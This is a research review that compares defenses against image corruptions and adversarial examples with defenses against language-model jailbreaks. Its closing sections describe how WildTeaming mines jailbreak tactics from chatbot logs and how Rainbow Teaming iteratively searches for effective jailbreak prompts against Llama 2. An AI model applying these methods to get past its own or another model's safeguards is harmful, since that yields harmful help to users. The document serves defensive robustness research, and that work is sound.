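# Diverse data or worst-case training: what image corruption defenses suggest about protecting language models from new jailbreaks

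## Corruptions, adversarial examples and jailbreaks

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep working correctly on inputs that differ from its training data. Much of the research on it studies image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. A classifier that recognizes a bus in a clear photograph may miss the same bus in fog, and an attacker can often make it fail with a change too small for the eye to notice. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a similar weakness. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusal. Researchers defend image classifiers mainly by training them on many varied distortions or on the worst distortion that a search can find. Both methods have counterparts for language models.

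### What can go wrong with an input

A corruption is an image distortion that nobody designed to fool the model, such as noise, fog, frost on a lens, blur from a moving camera or detail lost in compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a standard test of how well classifiers handle corruptions. The test applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test was meant to measure how a classifier copes with distortions that are new to it.

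To make an adversarial example, someone searches for a change to an input that makes the model fail. Random noise is a much weaker threat. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) starts from the observation that the same classifiers are fairly robust to random noise but vulnerable to worst-case changes. Random and worst-case distortions can look alike. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduces versions of snow, pixelation and other effects whose details an optimizer can adjust. The same effect did far more damage after optimization than before.

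A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to give harmful help it would otherwise refuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual safety training, in which developers show the model harmless responses to harmful requests, or pairs of answers with the harmless one labeled as better. A model that refused everything would be harmless but useless, so training has to teach the model which requests to refuse, and jailbreaks exploit its mistakes. Some jailbreaks give the model a role to play, and others hide the harmful question inside a different task. A rephrasing attack rewrites the request in fluent language. A suffix attack appends tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) chosen by optimization against a model. The standard example is GCG.

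Some of these attacks resemble adversarial images, and others resemble image corruptions. A GCG suffix is an adversarial example in the strict sense, since a search fitted it to a particular model. A request in the past tense, or in a language with little training data, is closer to a corruption. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes such prompts as natural inputs that lie just outside what the model saw in safety training. It also notes that a classifier should give the same label before and after a small change to the picture, while a language model has to avoid harmful output for any prompt, including one that is not close to any original.

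### Why a developer cannot list the inputs in advance

The most obvious obstacle is the number of possible inputs. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that nobody can search exhaustively for the inputs that elicit harmful behavior, and that the failures developers look for often differ systematically from those that appear after release. A failure can also be too rare to appear in an evaluation but still appear in use, because a typical evaluation contains hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed language models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

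Attackers also react to defenses. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a jailbreak detector, a separate classifier that flags suspicious prompts, holds up over time. The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated between February and December 2023. Piet and colleagues trained the detector on the first month and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. These attacks are old, and the study tested a detector rather than the language model itself. However, the increase in misses came from ordinary human-written jailbreaks. The dataset leaves out optimized suffixes, and Piet and colleagues assumed that no attacker was trying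 to evade the detector.

Finding jailbreaks has since become harder, at least for some models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) records a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. By December 2025, AISI had still found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models and found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The cost of an attack varied more than a hundredfold across the four. Failing to find a jailbreak below $14,000 is good evidence about the attacks the testers know how to run, but weaker evidence about attacks nobody has thought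 of yet.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Training a model means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong and small when it is right. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set out the two remedies for images as two versions of this task. In a common notation, data augmentation, which is training on randomly altered copies of the training data, solves

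$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\big]\Big]$$

and adversarial training, which is training on inputs that a search has altered to make the current model fail, solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $D$ is the distribution of such pairs. The model is $f$, with parameters $\theta$, $L$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. An alteration is $\delta$, and $x+\delta$ is the altered image (for blur or fog the plus sign is only shorthand). The formulas differ only in how they choose $\delta$. Data augmentation draws $\delta$ at random from a distribution $r$ and averages the loss over the draws. Adversarial training takes the single $\delta$ with the highest loss from the perturbation set $\Delta$,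 which contains all the alterations of an input that an attacker, or the training procedure, is allowed to make. A common perturbation set for images lets each pixel value move by at most 8 of the 255 steps on the brightness scale.

The same distinction applies to judging a finished model. Average-case robustness is its performance over alterations as they occur at random, and worst-case robustness is its performance on the most damaging alteration in the perturbation set. If $r$ draws only from $\Delta$, the maximum loss can never be smaller than the average, so a model with a low worst-case loss also has a low average loss. This would be a decisive argument for adversarial training if $\Delta$ contained every alteration the model will meet, but a limit of 8 brightness steps excludes most fog, and the guarantee doesn't extend to alterations outside the set. Data augmentation can sample distortions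 far larger than that, but it overlooks rare failures among them. Robey and colleagues add that adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images, while models trained by data augmentation remain fragile under small worst-case changes.

Computing the maximum in the formula for adversarial training takes a lot of work, because it requires an inner search for the allowed alteration of each training image on which the current model does worst. The standard search method for images is projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established it as the basis of adversarial training. The search starts at a random point within the allowed range around the image. It computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and then changes every pixel value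 slightly in the direction that increases it. If a step leads out of the perturbation set, the method moves the image back to the nearest allowed point, which is called projection. After a number of steps, the training procedure takes the altered image with its correct label and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on it. The next round needs a new search because the model has changed and a different alteration may now be the worst.

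Such a search could easily stop at a weak alteration and miss a much more damaging one. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They acknowledged that isolated, far more damaging alterations might still exist.

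The same procedure does not work on text, because a prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens and cannot be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can. Gradient methods therefore cannot generate text attacks directly, as Casper and colleagues explain. A developer who wants an inner search for prompts must either try discrete changes or search over the model's internal representations instead.

### Ten rewritings of one request

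A model can be much safer on average than in the worst case. Suppose it refuses nine out of ten rewritings of a harmful request. A person who picks a rewriting at random succeeds 10% of the time, but an attacker who can try all ten always succeeds.

Suppose two models are tested on 100 harmful requests, each rewritten in ten ways. The first model refuses nine rewritings of every request. The second refuses every rewriting of 90 requests and complies with every rewriting of the other 10. Both models answer 100 of the 1,000 prompts, so each has an average failure rate of 10%. An attacker who tries every rewriting gets harmful answers to all 100 requests from the first model and to 10 from the second. Two common measures differ in the same way if each rewriting stands for a different attack. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer,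 averages 10% for both models. The any-attack success rate, the share of requests for which at least one tested attack succeeds, is 100% for the first model and 10% for the second.

A real model may refuse a prompt on one occasion and comply with it on the next. Jones and colleagues therefore assign each query $i$ a probability $p_i$ of producing the harmful output. If the model answers each query once, the chance that at least one of $n$ queries succeeds is $1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$. An attacker with 100 queries that each work 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

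Robey and colleagues proposed a compromise between the two objectives, which requires the model to be right on most alterations but ignores the fraction $\rho$ on which it does worst. They argue that a few rare alterations cause many of the drawbacks of worst-case training. The compromise is sensible when distortions occur by chance. With $\rho$ at 10%, though, a model that refuses nine in ten rewritings of a harmful request would meet this requirement, and an attacker who kept trying rewritings would always find one that worked.

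### Three senses of "unseen"

Suppose the developer now trains the model to refuse the tenth rewriting too, and the attacker writes an eleventh. How much the training helps depends on how different the eleventh is from the earlier ones. Papers on defenses use "unseen" for at least three degrees of difference.

The mildest case is a new example of a known attack, such as the same suffix method run on another request or, for images, the same kind of fog on another photograph. Forecasting works reasonably well here. Jones and colleagues predicted the risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. They assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

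A larger step is a new attack of a known family, such as a new role-play script or a different algorithm for optimizing suffixes. The image equivalent is motion blur for a classifier trained only on defocus blur. Most of the change in the 2023 jailbreaks seems to have been this gradual, because Piet and colleagues could keep up by retraining their detector every week on its own labels. The share of missed jailbreaks fell from 4% to 0.3%, with one harmless query in a thousand wrongly flagged.

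The hardest case is a new family of attacks or corruptions, such as fluent rephrasing for a model trained against suffixes, or fog for a classifier trained on noise. Piet and colleagues report that self-labelling fails against completely novel attacks, and they needed a separate method to catch optimized suffixes. Hu and colleagues describe the reverse failure, in which a language model may refuse an elaborate optimized string but comply when the same request is translated into another language. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports more hopeful results for a defense that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. A version trained only on GCG attacks rejected 97.2% of attacks on average, and a version trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, rejected 96.4%. Training on both, plus human-written jailbreaks, gave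 96.6%. Such an average can hide one weak family, and the result also depends on how the experimenters divide attacks into families.

### The defenses to compare

Three defenses for language models correspond, more or less closely, to the image remedies.

- Training on diverse red-team data, meaning prompts that people or models write to make a model misbehave, resembles data augmentation, and *Active Attacks* (2025) traces its growth from human testers to automated methods, such as Rainbow Teaming, that generate broad collections of prompts.
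- Adversarial training on searched-for attacks runs the inner search over actual prompts, as in *GPT-Red* (2026), where OpenAI trains an attacker model and uses it to make its frontier models more robust.
- Adversarial training on internal representations keeps the gradient search and applies it inside the model, either to the vectors that represent the input tokens (continuous adversarial training, CAT) or to the activations of hidden layers (latent adversarial training, LAT).

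The formulas specify what a model trains on, but experiments are needed to show whether each of these methods generalizes to new attacks as its image counterpart does, and how far any protection extends beyond $r$ or $\Delta$. Hu and colleagues suspect that adversarial training for language models has so far concentrated on finding the worst alteration of each training prompt and neglected how well those prompts cover natural language. If they are right, a better search for these alterations would do little on its own against an unfamiliar family of jailbreaks, and more varied training data would help more.

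## What the image experiments found

Most of the relevant image experiments date from 2019 to 2023. Many use ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Varied training images helped most against corruptions, while adversarial training helped most against distortions optimized to fool the model. Some of the best results came from combining the two methods. Protection often weakened on distortions unlike those in training. Data augmentation is still a common remedy for corruptions, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes it as a dominant research direction that consistently improves robustness.

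### Three ways of making varied images

Classifiers of the late 2010s misclassified 22% of ordinary ImageNet test pictures and 64% of the corrupted pictures in ImageNet-C, a test introduced by Hendrycks and Dietterich. Adding corruptions to the training images does not necessarily solve this problem. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) pointed to earlier experiments in which networks memorized the particular corruptions they trained on and could not cope with new ones. The team therefore wanted training images too varied to memorize.

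AugMix uses simple operations, such as rotating a picture, shifting it or reducing its number of color levels. It makes three altered copies of each picture, applying one to three randomly chosen operations to each copy. It then blends the copies in random proportions and blends the result with the original. A long sequence of operations can make a picture unrecognizable, and blending limits the damage while keeping the variety. The training also penalizes the network for giving different predictions for the original and for two AugMix versions of it:

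$$L(p_{\text{orig}},\,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p_{\text{orig}};\,p_{\text{aug1}};\,p_{\text{aug2}}\big)$$

Each $p$ is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the categories, $y$ is the correct label, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the three predictions agree and grows as they become more different.

Hendrycks and colleagues excluded from AugMix every operation that overlaps with an ImageNet-C corruption, including changes to brightness and contrast and all blur and noise. The usual score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error (mCE). For each of 15 types of corruption, the model's total error over five levels of severity is divided by that of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The mCE is the average of these ratios as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. AugMix reduced the mCE of a ResNet-50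 from 80.6 to 68.4, and its error on ordinary pictures from 23.9% to 22.4%.

Most of this benefit seems to come from variety. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of AugMix separately on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories. The error was 26.9% with ordinary training. Random sequences of operations cut it to 17.0%, adding blending cut it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty cut it to 11.2%. Adversarial training helped much less with corruptions. The average error across four networks was 29.0% with ordinary training, 27.2% with adversarial training and 12.5% with AugMix. Adversarial training also raised the error on ordinary pictures from 5.4% to 17.3%.

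*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which creates varied training pictures using neural networks that turn one picture into another. One of these networks compresses pictures and another increases their resolution. DeepAugment randomly alters the network's calculations as it processes a picture, for example by setting some values to zero or reversing their sign. The output is a distorted but recognizable picture, and the classifier trains on these pictures along with the clean ones. Kaufmann and colleagues later measured an mCE of 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 65.7 with AugMix and 61.1 with DeepAugment. (The ordinary score differs from the 80.6 above because the two papers used different ResNet-50 models.) Combining AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 19 points, a larger gain than from training on 1,000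 times as much labeled data.

The benefit extended beyond artificial corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. They also tested classifiers on paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of familiar objects, where the two methods together cut the error from 63.9% to 53.2%. But a classifier of shop fronts trained on North American pictures misclassified 56.7% of French ones, and augmentation hardly changed this (55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment), which suggests that varied textures do little to prepare a classifier for unfamiliar architecture.

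In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) argued that training images should also be structurally complex, which random noise is not. PixMix mixes each training picture with fractals or with "feature visualizations", images made to strongly activate parts of a neural network. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, its error was 9.5%, compared with 26.4% for ordinary training and 12.4% for AugMix without its penalty. PixMix helped far less against adversarial examples. When a gradient search could move each pixel value by 2 of the 255 brightness steps, the error on CIFAR-10 was 82.1% with PixMix and 91.3% without it. On ImageNet, the same attack reduced accuracy to zero for every augmentation method tested.

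### Why resemblance matters

None of these methods trained on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so it seemed like a fair test of robustness to new distortions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) questioned this with a small experiment in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained networks on different alterations and tested them on motion blur, which none of the networks had seen. Geometric alterations such as shifts helped a lot, but color alterations didn't help. This is probably because AugMix-style blending overlays shifted copies of a picture, which looks much like blur.

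To test the idea more widely, Mintun and colleagues needed a measure of resemblance. They represented each alteration by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

$$d=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\;\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\rVert.$$

Here $\mathbb{A}$ is a large sample of the alterations that the augmentation method produces, $f(a)$ is the average change that alteration $a$ causes, and $\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]$ is the same quantity averaged over many instances of the corruption. The formula takes the minimum because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

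They then compared 512 augmentation methods, one for every subset of nine basic operations. The distance correlated strongly with the error (rank correlation above 0.6) for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much from picture to picture that the measure represents it poorly.

If augmentations help on ImageNet-C because they resemble its corruptions, they should help less on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, adjusting the severity so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on both sets. Every augmentation method they tried did worse on the new set.

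| Training images | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (random noise in part of the picture) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix were equally good on ImageNet-C. On the dissimilar corruptions, Patch Gaussian kept about 1 of its 9 points of improvement and AugMix kept about 5. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix kept more than half of its 17 points. Broad augmentation therefore also helped on corruptions unlike those in the benchmark, although the gains varied widely. The combination cut the error on one kind of regular wave pattern from 79% to 48%, but on a corruption called inverse sparkles only from 77% to 74%.

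Mintun and colleagues also checked five robust models that do not rely mainly on augmentation and found no consistent drop on the new corruptions, so the new set is unlikely to have been simply harder. Adding unrelated alterations to the training mixture did little harm as long as the mixture also contained something similar to the test corruption. A developer who does not know which corruptions a model will face can therefore add more kinds of distortion with little downside.

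### Corruptions that adversarial training makes worse

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) found that adversarial training helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. On CIFAR-10 pictures, it raised accuracy from 68% to 83% with shot noise, the graininess of photographs taken in low light, and from 57% to 80% with blurring like that of frosted glass. But it lowered accuracy from 90% to 73% with fog and from 82% to 77% with low contrast.

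Yin and colleagues explain much of the pattern by frequency. High frequencies are rapid changes from one pixel to the next, and low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture. Noise has much more high-frequency content than natural pictures do, and many kinds of blur alter or remove high frequencies. Fog and low contrast mainly affect low frequencies. An ordinary classifier relies on both high and low frequencies. In one experiment, classifiers got more than half of ImageNet pictures right using only high-frequency detail that people can barely see. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on such detail and more on gradual changes, which fog disturbs.

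The search is at most part of the cause of this trade-off. Yin and colleagues trained another network on random noise, and its accuracy also fell, to 72% in fog and 57% at low contrast. AutoAugment, a more varied augmentation method, uses a mixture of image operations chosen to improve accuracy on ordinary pictures. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations before the test, and it still improved accuracy on all but one of the corruptions, reaching 95% on both fog and low contrast. The other two networks probably did worse because their training covered a narrow range of distortions.

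Frequency does not explain everything, however. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog. Accuracy in the heaviest fog dropped from 74% to 46%, so matching that one statistic was not enough to protect against fog.

Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of a new family of attacks. They trained networks on all the available corruptions except one, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy improved on 12 of the 13 corruptions tested this way. It rose from 54% to 90% on impulse noise, when the training data still included other kinds of noise. It rose by less than one point on fog, which was not closely related to any corruption in the training data, but accuracy on fog was already 90% and had less room to improve. These results fit Mintun and colleagues' finding, and they also mean that training on corruptions can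 generalize if the range of corruptions is broad enough.

Adversarial training also did badly on the unusual renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues measured an error rate of 68.6% for an adversarially trained network and 63.9% for an ordinary one. Part of the problem was that the adversarially trained network was less accurate in general. Its error rate on ordinary photographs of the same objects was 25.1%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary network.

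### Random and optimized versions of the same distortion

ImageNet-UA, the benchmark in Kaufmann and colleagues' paper, adds an attacker, which ImageNet-C lacks. The attacker has full access to the model and uses projected gradient descent, the search method described earlier, to adjust the settings of a distortion. The snow attack places flakes on the picture and then adjusts the intensity of each flake to make the classifier fail. The elastic attack stretches and bends the picture, and the JPEG attack changes the numbers stored in a compressed image file. A limit on how far the settings may move defines the perturbation set. Under the benchmark's rules, developers may not train on the test attacks.

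The later version of the benchmark includes models from 2023 and has eight main attacks. Its score, UA2 (for Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy), is the average accuracy under these attacks at a medium strength:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the accuracy of model $f$ under attack $A$ with limit $\varepsilon_A$. The distorted pictures remain easy for people, who chose the right label for 91% of them and for 95% of clean pictures. In one comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues, trying 1,000 random settings for each picture left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient search reduced it to 7.2%.

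An ordinary ResNet-50 has a UA2 of only 1.6%. Kaufmann and colleagues compared two common forms of adversarial training. L-infinity training limits how far any single pixel value may move. L2 training limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so the search can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. L2 training raised UA2 to 13.9%, and L-infinity training with a limit of 8 brightness steps raised it to 10.0%. But accuracy on clean pictures fell sharply, from 76.1% to 56.1% with L2 training and to 54.5% with L-infinity training.

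Kaufmann and colleagues also tested the same distortions with random settings, which gives the most direct comparison between augmentation and adversarial training.

| Training of ResNet-50 | mCE on ImageNet-C (lower is better) | Accuracy, random distortions | Accuracy, optimized distortions (UA2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2% | 3.0% |
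| Mixup (blends of two pictures and their labels) | 69.2 | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| L-infinity adversarial training | 85.1 | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| L2 adversarial training | 89.0 | 43.2% | 13.9% |

All three augmentation methods beat ordinary training on random distortions, while adversarial training did worse than ordinary training. The order reversed on optimized distortions, where adversarial training was clearly ahead. Both tests used the same network, pictures and kinds of distortion, so the reversal came from optimizing the distortions.

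Adversarial training looks better on random distortions when judged by how much accuracy is lost relative to clean pictures. The L2-trained network lost 13 points, dropping from 56.1% to 43.2%, while the ordinary network lost 21, dropping from 76.1% to 55.2%. But the ordinary network was still more accurate on the distorted pictures, and final accuracy is what matters when choosing a classifier.

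Augmentation can compete with mild adversarial training. CutMix, which replaces part of a picture with a patch from another and mixes their labels, reached a UA2 of about 6% and raised clean accuracy to 78.6%. Adversarial training with a small L2 limit reached 6.4%, but its clean accuracy was 69.1%. More variety did not always help. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix gave a UA2 of 1.8%, less than either alone, even though the combination performs best of these methods on corruptions.

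Adversarial training also seems to protect better against attacks that resemble those used in training. The L2-trained ResNet-50 classified 39.7% of pictures correctly under the JPEG attack, which makes small changes spread over the picture, but only 0.3% under an attack that overlays colored polygons. Without the JPEG attack, its average accuracy was still about 10%, compared with 2% for the ordinary network, so the training did protect against several distortions that look nothing like small pixel changes, though very unevenly.

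Some newer networks did better without any adversarial training. DINOv2, a large 2023 model trained on a huge collection of unlabeled pictures, had a UA2 of about 27%. This is twice the score of the L2-trained ResNet-50, but the models differ so much in size and training data that the comparison is weak evidence about adversarial training. The score may also be too high, because UA2 relies on a kind of search that may have missed some of DINOv2's failures. With that kind of search, DINOv2 seemed to keep an accuracy of 15.3% against ordinary L-infinity attacks, but a stronger set of searches reduced it to zero. The same stronger searches reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

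### Why the first ImageNet-UA looked kinder to augmentation

An earlier version of the same paper, by a partly different group of authors, gave a more favorable picture of augmentation. In that version, Kang, Sun and colleagues found that AugMix raised a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without any loss of clean accuracy. They concluded that defenses without adversarial examples were a promising direction. L2 training raised the score from 14.0 to 50.7, with clean accuracy falling from 86.7% to 76.8%. (The starting scores differ because the augmented networks had learned all 1,000 ImageNet categories and the adversarially trained ones only 100.)

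The earlier score, mUAR (mean Unforeseen Attack Robustness), is built differently from UA2. For each attack it adds up the model's accuracy at six strengths and compares the total with what adversarial training against that same attack can achieve:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,f)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against attack $A$ reaches at strength $\varepsilon_k$. The mUAR is the average UAR over six attacks, including fog and snow. A score of 23.2 is relative to ATA, so it does not mean that the network got 23.2% of pictures right.

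Several features of the older test made partial robustness easier to see. An undefended network could withstand some of its weakest attacks, while nearly every ResNet-50 without adversarial training scores close to zero at UA2's single medium strength. The older test used 100 categories rather than 1,000, which left fewer ways to be wrong. The attacker also had to make the network choose a particular wrong category, which is harder than causing any mistake. The attacks differed too. AugMix roughly doubled the score against snow and nearly doubled it against fog, but did not improve it against the JPEG attack.

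The ranking is the same in both versions. AugMix helped somewhat (its UA2 rose from 1.6% to 3.5%), and L2 training helped much more. The versions differ mostly in how visible a modest gain is. Such a gain in robustness to weak attacks is useful against people who make little effort but nearly useless against a determined search.

In the older version, Kang and colleagues also varied the strength of adversarial training. As they raised the L-infinity limit from 1 to 32 brightness steps, the mUAR rose from 30.7 to a peak of 42.3 at 4 steps, then fell to 31.8. The score against L-infinity attacks kept rising over most of that range, so a developer who tested only against the training attack would have missed the decline. UA2 shows no such decline, but the reported ResNet-50 results stop at 8 steps, where the older score had barely begun to fall. Training on L-infinity and L2 attacks together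 took twice the computation of L2 training alone and raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9.

### Searching over a broader set

Augmentation and adversarial training are easy to combine, because a search can choose among varied distortions. ANT, one of the methods that Mintun and colleagues tested, searches for the most damaging distribution of random noise and trains on noise drawn from it. Its error was 48.8% on ImageNet-C and 53.9% on the dissimilar corruptions. AugMix, which uses no search, had errors of 49.2% and 52.4%. The models came from different training set-ups, but the figures suggest that searching within one kind of distortion does little to extend protection to other kinds.

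Two methods from 2021 search over broader sets of alterations. AugMax keeps AugMix's randomly chosen operations but searches for the blend that the current model handles worst. AdversarialAugment (AdA) changes image-to-image networks to alter images, as DeepAugment does, but it searches for changes that raise the classifier's loss. Both methods keep the maximum from the adversarial training formula and take it over a set $\Delta$ of the large, varied alterations usual in augmentation.

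Another approach keeps the search the same and varies the pictures it starts from. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 15.0% with PixMix, 37.3% with L-infinity training and 45.1% with both. Adding PixMix to adversarial training also raised clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. With a larger limit of 8 brightness steps, adding PixMix raised UA2 from 41.4% to 47.4%. The network trained with PixMix alone had a different design, so its 15.0% is only a rough comparison, but the adversarially trained networks had the same design with and without PixMix. This is good evidence that varied data adds something the search does not. But it comes from small pictures and one augmentation method, and the ImageNet result for DeepAugment and AugMix gives reason to doubt that every combination will work.

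Another approach changes how the perturbation set measures distance. Shifting a picture slightly alters many pixel values but hardly changes how it looks, so pixel limits exclude many harmless-looking alterations. Perceptual adversarial training instead limits how different the altered picture would look to a person, as estimated from the hidden layers of an image classifier. On 100 ImageNet categories its UA2 was 26.2%, compared with 17.5% for L-infinity training and 25.0% for L2 training (the paper's main text gives a lower figure, 22.6%, for its best pixel-based comparison). The gain over L2 is small, but clean accuracy was also higher, at 75.0% compared with 71.6%. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's higher-level features, an idea from a theory of when robustness transfers between attacks, raised UA2 to 29.5% and lowered clean accuracy to 69.4%. Casper and colleagues, who also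 tested a ResNet-50, searched for alterations of the hidden layers themselves.

### The result as four testable statements

The image experiments support four statements that further experiments could contradict.

1. On random versions of a distortion, models trained on varied data are more accurate than adversarially trained ones, and on optimized versions of the same distortion the order reverses.
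2. Augmentation helps less as the test distortions become less similar to the training images, and a broad mixture keeps more of its benefit than a narrow one.
3. Adversarial training on small pixel changes gives some protection against many other optimized distortions, but it lowers accuracy on clean pictures and on some corruptions, and beyond a certain strength it also reduces the protection against other attacks.
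4. Adversarial training on suitably varied data protects better against unforeseen optimized distortions than either method alone.

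## The case for diverse red-team data

The argument for diverse red-team data starts from the claim that most new jailbreaks recombine tricks that people have used before. If so, a model that has learned to refuse the common tricks in many combinations should refuse most new attacks too. As with data augmentation for images, a varied collection of attacks is more likely than a narrow one to include something similar to the next attack.

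Chatbot logs give the claim some support. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a study from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, examined 16,854 harmful prompts that ordinary users had written to chatbots. The average prompt combined about six tactics. The researchers counted 105,438 uses of tactics and grouped those with similar definitions into 5,688 distinct tactics, so each appeared more than 18 times on average. However, the prompts came from two sets of logs, with 2,526 distinct tactics in one and 3,903 in the other. If the grouping was consistent, the two sets shared only about 740 tactics, and a third set would probably contain many new ones. Some of those might be minor variants of familiar tactics, since a list of thousands includes fine distinctions.

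### How the data are made

WildTeaming takes its tactics from those logs. The researchers kept prompts from conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, provided the prompts also got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then separated the plain request from the tactics in every prompt they had kept, and described any tactic not yet on the list. To make a new jailbreak, a language model rewrites a plain harmful request using a random selection of tactics. Two filters discard results that are off topic or no longer harmful.

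The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, contains about 262,000 prompts with responses. About half are harmful prompts paired with refusals, made up of 82,728 jailbreaks that each combine two to seven tactics and 50,050 plain requests. The other half are harmless prompts paired with helpful answers, made up of 50,050 questions that sound dangerous and 78,706 prompts that look like jailbreaks but contain no harmful request.

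Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, search for prompts instead of mining them. Their grid has ten risk categories along one side and ten attack styles, such as role play, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. After filling the grid with first attempts, the search repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a random prompt from the grid and a different cell to aim for, favoring cells whose current prompts are weak.
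2. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the new risk category and once to fit the new attack style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. The target model answers the new prompt.
4. Another language model compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The prompt that drew the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2-chat 7B, a small open model from Meta. Without the similarity check in the second step, 99% worked, but they were much more alike because the search reused the same effective prompts in many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times to get 1,500 prompts. They trained on 1,200 of them, with refusals written by a larger Llama model, and kept 300 for testing.

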